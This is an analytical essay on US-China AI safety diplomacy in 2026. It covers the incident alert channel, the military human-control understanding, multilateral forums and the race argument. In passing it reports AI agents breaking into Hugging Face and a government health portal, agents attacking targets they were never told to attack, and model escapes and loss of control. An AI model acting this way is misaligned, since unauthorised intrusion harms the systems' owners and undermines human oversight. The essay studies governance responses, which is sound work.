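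Biden and Xi reached an understanding on nuclear weapons in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), in Concordia AI's newsletter, describes it more narrowly as an agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. Under the narrower version, a general could still order a launch because an AI system had misread radar data. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines and detailed risk assessments instead.

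The promise was easy for both governments to make, since neither is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. Sullivan valued it mainly because it showed that they could agree on something about AI. He advised the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found the team not particularly interested. The two countries did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

### Beijing, May 2026

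That changed when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. They quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026.

China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments, but it gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, which addresses misuse. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader purpose when he said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

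That week, Chinese specialists published their own proposals, which Concordia AI collected. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow projects, such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on safety testing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to share incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not let the United States set the terms alone. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. These writers do not speak for the government, but they addressed the subject that Chinese delegates had reportedly dismissed in Geneva.

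Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. They took about four months.

### The September agreement

On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The news site Arab48 reported that Bessent said before the summit that they had discussed uncontrolled agents as well as cyberattacks by non-state groups. So the American agenda had grown since May to include a form of loss of control.

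China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI and said it took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the US side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Both men are in charge of economic policy and meet often, which helps keep AI under discussion, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too.

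Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate accounts of what the presidents had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
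| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*), and Chinese officials continued to say "AI".

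The Trump administration uses "SI" for all AI, so both governments promised the same thing. The difference in wording could still cause trouble in an emergency if someone argued that the promise did not cover a destructive agent because it was too clumsy to count as super intelligent. A written definition would prevent that argument.

Xi told Trump that they should together guard against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI. But Trump had recently dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and he told reporters afterwards that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to share it. Most estimates from late 2026 put the lead at roughly four to nine months.

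Trump could hold these views and still want the channel, because even a president who expects nothing worse from AI than an embarrassing hack has good reason to want a quick way to explain it to a nuclear-armed rival. The agreement therefore shows that both governments fear a misunderstanding, but not that either fears a catastrophe.

### What the incident channel still lacks

Agents built with OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health data portal. If such agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, officials there would see an intrusion from American computers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how the US or China would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

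For the channel to help, several things would have to happen quickly:

1. The company notices what its agent has done and tells its own government.
2. That government decides the incident is serious enough to report.
3. A known office in one country contacts a known office in the other.
4. The officials who receive the warning judge whether to believe it.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. China has required this since 2025. In the United States, only some states require such reports, and Trump's task force has yet to advise on a federal requirement, so the White House might learn of an incident from the news or from Beijing.

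The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident, and experts disagree. Triolo would include an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably meet Triolo's test if the company were Chinese, but it might not meet Chan's. A high threshold would limit the number of trivial alerts officials receive. But the most useful warnings about loss of control may come from escapes that did little damage, because they show what a model can do before it does something worse.

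Neither government has named an agency to run the channel. Arab48 noted in September that the White House had given no responsible body, operating procedure or list of incident types. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Triolo thinks the job needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions. CAISI would be a natural choice for the United States. China has no close equivalent, because CnAISDA is an association of existing organisations. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says a warning about nuclear command systems should go quickly to the two leaders.

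The last step depends on trust. A government that explains how a model escaped may reveal the model's abilities or the weaknesses of its own defences, so it might say too little to be believed.

Chinese negotiators seem to know about most of these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to a person involved in the negotiations. It reported that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The commentary, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests agreeing on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It also suggests obliging the two countries to report over the telephone line, with set deadlines, required information and consequences for failing to report.

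### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go further than the incident channel, since testing can find a dangerous ability before anything goes wrong. He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

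Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump rejected global rules on AI, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi also asked for closer coordination between the two countries to guard against AI safety risks, according to the official Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026).

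The contrast between Trump and Xi is real but easy to exaggerate. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant national rather than global rules, or he may have been inconsistent. Xi's appeal, at least in the official account, included no proposed limit on any model.

Bessent described the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he gave a different rule, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation. Bessent seemed to settle on the second when he added that "no major military operation should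 be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That version would allow an officer to approve an attack and then leave AI to run it.

Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Global Times report on the meeting omits the understanding. China may well have agreed, since Xi has repeatedly asked for human control of AI, but the public evidence comes from one American official. If both armed forces kept to it, the understanding would reduce the chance that software starts a war by mistake, but it would not address a commercial model that escapes from its developer.

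### Did the November dialogue take place?

The presidents' meeting was separate from the dialogue session they had promised in September. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two countries had set the session for 27 November and were preparing for it as part of their trade consultations. In a Caixin article on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri urged them to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The article's caption still described the session as due that month.

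Neither government appears to have announced by 5 December that the session took place, and neither has published a result. Officials may have met in private or postponed the meeting. United Daily News wrote that the September commitment was to hold another round in the fourth quarter. A December session would still fit that account, but not the one the Chinese government published. There is no sign yet of the definition of an incident, the reporting rules or the exchange of testing methods that the session was meant to produce.

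Experts had low expectations from the start. They told VOA that an initial exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough to show that the United States and China were serious. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was to discuss how each country saw the risks and what it could do at home. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

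### What each side suspects

Many Chinese officials suspect that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. They can point to the chip controls that began in 2022, and to the timing of new ones, such as the US Commerce Department's restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, which came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry called these restrictions an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman warned of a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

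Bessent's argument makes the suspicion easy to understand. After Shenzhen, he said the best protection against foreign AI was for American labs to keep their lead, and called them "our shield", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). If American safety depends on staying ahead, slowing China becomes a safety measure, and China has nothing to gain by helping with it.

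Some Americans suspect that China uses talks to win access and time. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it has chosen a different path, and he doubts its claims to know little about the risks of more general AI. The newspaper describes an earlier pattern in which Beijing presents itself as the weaker party and wins concessions that Washington later regrets, as with China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Americans also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A White House memo in April 2026 described "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind and warned that the copying strips out safeguards, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns.

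Both suspicions have some basis, but neither explains the September agreement well. An incident channel gives China no chips or models, and Chinese officials accepted it even though the talks had left out chip controls, which were reportedly almost all they had wanted to discuss in Geneva. Washington gains little competitive advantage from the channel, because the best-known escapes so far have involved American models and it would have to admit its own companies' accidents first. Xi also went ahead in Shenzhen with his appeal for joint safety work despite the new chip rule. Narrow agreements can evidently survive the dispute over chips, but a treaty limiting frontier models would require far more trust.

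Experts disagree about whether the American lead in AI helps the talks. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to approve them, though he considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He says the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows. If both are right, the talks would become harder as the gap shrank, even though they would be more necessary then.

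### The G7 at Évian

France held the 2026 summit of the G7, a group of six large Western economies and Japan, at Évian from 15 to 17 June. Five G7 members host frontier AI labs (the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan). South Korea attended as a guest, and China did not take part.

President Macron also invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, to a working lunch with the leaders. According to Brookings, they discussed regulation, networks and infrastructure. The leaders adopted nine declarations. The main one on AI was about children, and included commitments on age-appropriate chatbots and AI-generated images of sexual abuse. The leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents, which could help with catastrophic risk if it covered AI models' escapes and dangerous abilities as well as everyday failures.

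The leaders' texts left out the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers, which their digital ministers had updated only weeks earlier. Companies use the scheme to describe how they manage risks, so endorsing it in a sentence would have been an easy way to show concern. Almost every frontier lab outside China is based in the countries of the six host governments that met at Évian. Those governments were therefore better placed than any other group to agree on something about frontier models, but they chose to agree on child safety instead. Macron's Paris Call in November addressed the harder subject of frontier models, but France and Canada were the only two of the six to sign it.

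### The United Nations in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first such forum to include every host country on the same terms, because all 193 member states could take part. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI was one of its four themes. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a global system of governance and for controls on autonomous weapons.

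During the preparations, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building capacity (skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This is weak evidence about the nine governments that host frontier labs, because most of the UN's members have no such lab, and a government that cannot yet use AI widely may reasonably want access before safeguards.

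The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The previous month it had gathered 34 other countries in Washington to sign a statement in favour of growth through AI, so its low-level presence in Geneva reflected which subjects and forums it preferred. The European Union, which represents France among others, warned against a race to the bottom and asked for independent scientific evidence. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its foreign ministry repeated this in September when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington were enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Geneva that week, CAICT launched an initiative to pool model-testing resources across countries. The initiative could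 become useful for addressing catastrophic risk, but only if the shared tests cover dangerous abilities.

The most relevant work at the meeting came from the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented its first report there. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel described the same evidence dilemma as the *International AI Safety Report* and likewise made no policy recommendations, because its chairs feared that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

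This gives the UN an official account of the control problem, which governments that distrust Western reports may find easier to accept. But governments have not agreed to act on it. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Participants in a Brookings discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much without US-Chinese cooperation on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. At the UN in September, Trump rejected global control, which supported their doubts.

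### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, none of them Western, signed the founding agreement in the city on 16 July. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and ten African countries, according to Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*.

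WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, and Chinese officials present it mainly as a way to help developing countries build and use AI. Xi gave his July speech on keeping AI under human control the next day, at the World AI Conference, and it placed no duty on WAICO's members. At the same event, China's state planning commission published an action plan for AI cooperation that covered eight areas, one of which was security governance. Some participants in the Brookings discussion said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments.

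A development body could still help with safety, for example by teaching governments to test the open-weight models that their companies download from China. Many of these countries have no institute that could run such tests. WAICO's membership limits what else it could achieve, because the American labs, which build the most capable models, could ignore even a strict WAICO rule on frontier models.

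## Why do governments differ, and why do they change their minds?

Striking events best explain when governments changed course, especially in Washington, where policy moved within weeks of the Mythos announcement. They do not explain what governments then chose to do, which depended more on domestic politics, industrial interests and, in China, the wish for diplomatic standing. American politicians and companies also argue that the United States cannot slow down while China continues. That argument depends partly on how concerned they believe China is about catastrophic AI risk, and they may be wrong.

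Each of the main explanations makes a prediction that can be compared with the order of events:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the frontier | Concern rises as a country's own models become dangerous |
| Striking events | Concern rises soon after an alarming model or incident |
| Industrial interest | A government resists rules that would hurt its main AI company, especially if it has only one |
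| Change of government | Policy shifts when a new leader takes office and is stable in between |
| Public opinion | Governments act sooner where voters worry more |
| Diplomatic standing | Governments warn mainly in front of foreign audiences, at little cost to themselves |

Timing can refute an explanation but cannot prove one, because there are only nine host countries and Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in affected all of them within a few months.

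### Closeness to the frontier

China is the strongest evidence for this explanation. When Chinese models lagged behind American ones, officials treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant, low priority and thought regulating applications was enough, according to Xiaomeng Lu in DigiChina's forum. The standards committee TC260 gave more specific warnings in 2025 and 2026, as the gap narrowed.

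But in 2024, when TC260 was still writing about future systems, it described AI that copies itself and seeks power. Models everywhere also improved over those two years, so Chinese officials may have been reacting to American models rather than their own. The minister of state security named two American models in the September 2026 warning.

The explanation fails for the United States. American labs led throughout, yet the federal government dropped its reporting rules in January 2025. It also fails for Britain, whose prime minister gives some of the clearest warnings even though an American company owns the country's only frontier lab.

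A country's distance from the frontier may still affect which danger its government fears. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect runaway self-improvement soon, and that policymakers seem to agree. If so, they would have little reason to slow down. This conjecture is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with TC260's statement that same month that AI was already beginning to accelerate its own development.

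### Striking events

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis can open a short "window" in which officials take up ideas they had ignored. The Trump administration's shift on AI safety in 2026 fits this well. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that Trump's team began to take AI safety more seriously in the month after Anthropic started briefing officials on Mythos. The same president and party were in power throughout, so a change of government can't explain the shift.

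Industry objections also shaped the response to Mythos by helping to weaken Trump's June order. The order covered only hacking, the danger that Mythos had made visible.

Events explain less about China and Britain. Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo three months before Mythos, so Mythos cannot have started the change in China. Chinese officials did become more specific after the Hugging Face break-in, and Chan links their attention to cybersecurity with the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent tool, in China. Britain set up its institute in 2023 without any comparable incident.

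### Companies and ministries

Political scientists have good reasons to expect industry to win disputes over safety rules. James Q. Wilson pointed out in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that when a few companies bear a rule's costs and the whole public shares its benefits, the companies have more reason than the public to organise. Rules against catastrophe are an extreme case, because nobody can identify the people they have saved.

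French policy closely matches Mistral's interests. France resisted binding rules on models in 2023, and Mistral signed the Paris Call that Macron promoted in 2026, so France has not yet clearly acted against the interests of its main AI company. It is less certain that Mistral caused the policy, since Italy, which hosts no frontier lab, opposed the same rules. South Korea has large AI companies and still passed a law regulating AI, although its fines are too small to affect them much.

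In the United States, the government has been less cautious than part of its industry. Trump refused to slow AI development when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for it, so companies do not simply dictate policy there. Companies' interests are also mixed. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, summarising reporting by *The Guardian*, Anthropic has spent millions of dollars lobbying for stronger regulation but says it will strongly oppose any policy that it thinks would help China overtake the United States.

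Some of the competing interests in China are inside the state. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) says the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security favor control, while the state planning commission and the industry ministry favor speed. The planning commission and industry ministry are central to a plan to raise the adoption of AI agents and new smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee accepts that the division is less clear in practice, and thinks that officials and scientists who focus on frontier risk have much less power than either group. This would explain why Beijing issues more warnings but keeps open release easy, though the explanation remains a conjecture because outsiders cannot observe negotiations between the ministries.

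### New leaders, voters and prestige

A change of government clearly mattered in the United States, where Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. But new leadership cannot explain the changes in China or France, which kept the same leaders throughout. The evidence from Britain is mixed. Labour came to power promising a law and then postponed it, and Burnham's arrival brought stronger warnings but no law.

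Public opinion is the weakest explanation, because countries' levels of worry match their rules poorly. It also doesn't explain the change in American policy, since the federal government abandoned its existing rules between 2024 and 2026, while Americans were becoming more pessimistic about AI. Voters may have more influence on American states and Congress, but the evidence does not separate their influence from that of incidents and lobbying.

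The wish for diplomatic standing explains part of China's behaviour. China proposed international plans for AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) predicts that China's reputation will benefit even if its involvement has been more performance than substance. According to Gewirtz, Beijing was cold towards the Biden administration's first requests to discuss AI safety, but became more willing once it saw that other countries expected China and the United States to lead and that talking had little downside.

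A wish for prestige does not explain China's detailed guidance for its own developers. It also does not explain what governments say about AI, since Sunak used the Bletchley summit to warn about catastrophe and Macron used the Paris summit to attract investment.

### The race argument

Politicians and companies often justify less caution by pointing to a rival. The argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it a large military and economic advantage.
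2. The rival is close enough to take the lead.
3. The rival will not slow down, whatever its competitor does.
4. The rival would take fewer precautions, or would use its lead to dominate other countries.
5. Slowing down alone would therefore hand over the lead without making the world safer.

The conclusion is reasonable if the first four steps are true, but each needs evidence. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that "lead" is too vague. One country may have the best model while the other uses more AI in its factories, and high test scores do not give a country the capacity to build drones. An overwhelming American lead could also frighten Beijing into acting against Taiwan or American AI projects before it was too late.

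Americans have used the argument to support very different policies:

- **Against regulation:** The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety rules, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.
- **For a government programme:** In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a new Manhattan Project to reach superintelligence before China. A commission that advises Congress made a similar recommendation months later, according to Guancha.
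- **For chip controls:** Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China could catch up.
- **For more time:** Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want a longer American lead partly to give the country time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations.

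The race argument therefore does not determine how cautious a leading country should be. A longer lead could give the country time for more safety work, but its government could also cite the fear of losing that lead as a reason to reject safety work altogether.

Forecasts of when the race will be decided have also moved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. In 2026 Anthropic published a paper on the same rivalry, looking ahead to 2028. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises that paper's assumption that everything important will happen within two years. A government that keeps treating the next two years as decisive will never find a good time to slow down, although the delay does not prove the forecast wrong.

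Some Chinese developers reason in a similar way. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, expects AI to match his programming skills within a year. He wrote that other companies would build such models even if he held his own back, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (quoted in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He also does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI widely. His post is one employee's opinion and is not evidence of government policy.

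### Amodei's essay and the Chinese reply

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei had earlier described substantially slowing AI as untenable. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

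His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to allow this immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

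Amodei kept the race argument but used it to argue that democracies could slow down by no more than their lead. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he wrote that projects linked to China's Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He also supported tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

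Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but most estimates put the American lead at less than a year. Democracies acting alone could not gain that much time unless they first widened the lead. The plan therefore needs either Chinese cooperation or stronger restrictions on China, but the restrictions make cooperation harder.

Chinese state media concentrated on the restrictions. The *Global Times* said Amodei's real aim was to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. *China Daily* alleged that he also wanted to win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, but said China and the US should cooperate on risks neither could manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put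 brakes on AI development*.

The charge of exclusion is overstated, because the third part of the plan seeks agreement with governments like China's. But China would have no say in the first two parts, and the chip controls would apply to it whatever it did about safety.

Trump rejected the slowdown by arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", a simpler version of the race argument. Before Xi's visit later that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, according to Lee.

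### How a mistaken belief can cause a race

Two governments can end up racing even if both would prefer to slow down together. The table gives each outcome two invented scores, the American first and the Chinese second. Higher is better.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each government likes a joint slowdown best and slowing alone least. If each were sure the other would slow, both would slow and get their highest payoff, 4.

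If each government thinks there is only an even chance that the other will slow, slowing would score either 4 or 0, an average of 2. Racing would score either 3 or 2, an average of 2.5. Both governments therefore race and score 2 each, half of what each would have scored if both had slowed. With these numbers, a government should slow only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will.

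Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. The American political scientist Robert Jervis used it in 1978 to explain how countries that want peace can still arm against each other. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that leaders tend to assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious and to see a rival as more united than it is. Both habits would make the mistake in the table more likely. Once both countries are racing, each can also take that as proof that the other never cared about safety.

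Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly writes that, without better information about AI, leaders will assume "that the other side is sacrificing any action on safety", as quoted in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. That assumption is wrong about Chinese officials, who have written in detail about loss of control, but it is closer to the truth for Chinese companies. Only five of the ten leading ones published safety test results with any release over the previous year, according to Concordia AI figures in the same article. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that Beijing regards America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

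But the claim that mistaken beliefs are causing the present race is only a conjecture. The model assumes that both governments would like a joint slowdown, and neither has said so. If China scored 5 for racing while the United States slowed, racing would be its best choice whatever it believed, and reassurance from Washington would not change that. Trump's refusal to slow and Chan's account of Chinese thinking suggest that the governments may prefer to continue racing.

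The table also treats each country as a single player, although companies in the same country race each other. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic pushes other labs to go faster by racing towards superintelligence itself, even if it also encourages them to be safer. So even if two governments trusted each other completely, they would still have to restrain their own companies.

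If the problem is mistaken belief, more openness would help, depending on what the countries reveal. *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of competing AI developers by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that teams can take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Sharing safety tests and incident reports may therefore make a race less dangerous than sharing news of progress would. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to slow down if the other does too, with inspections. Such an offer would help show whether the obstacle is belief or preference.
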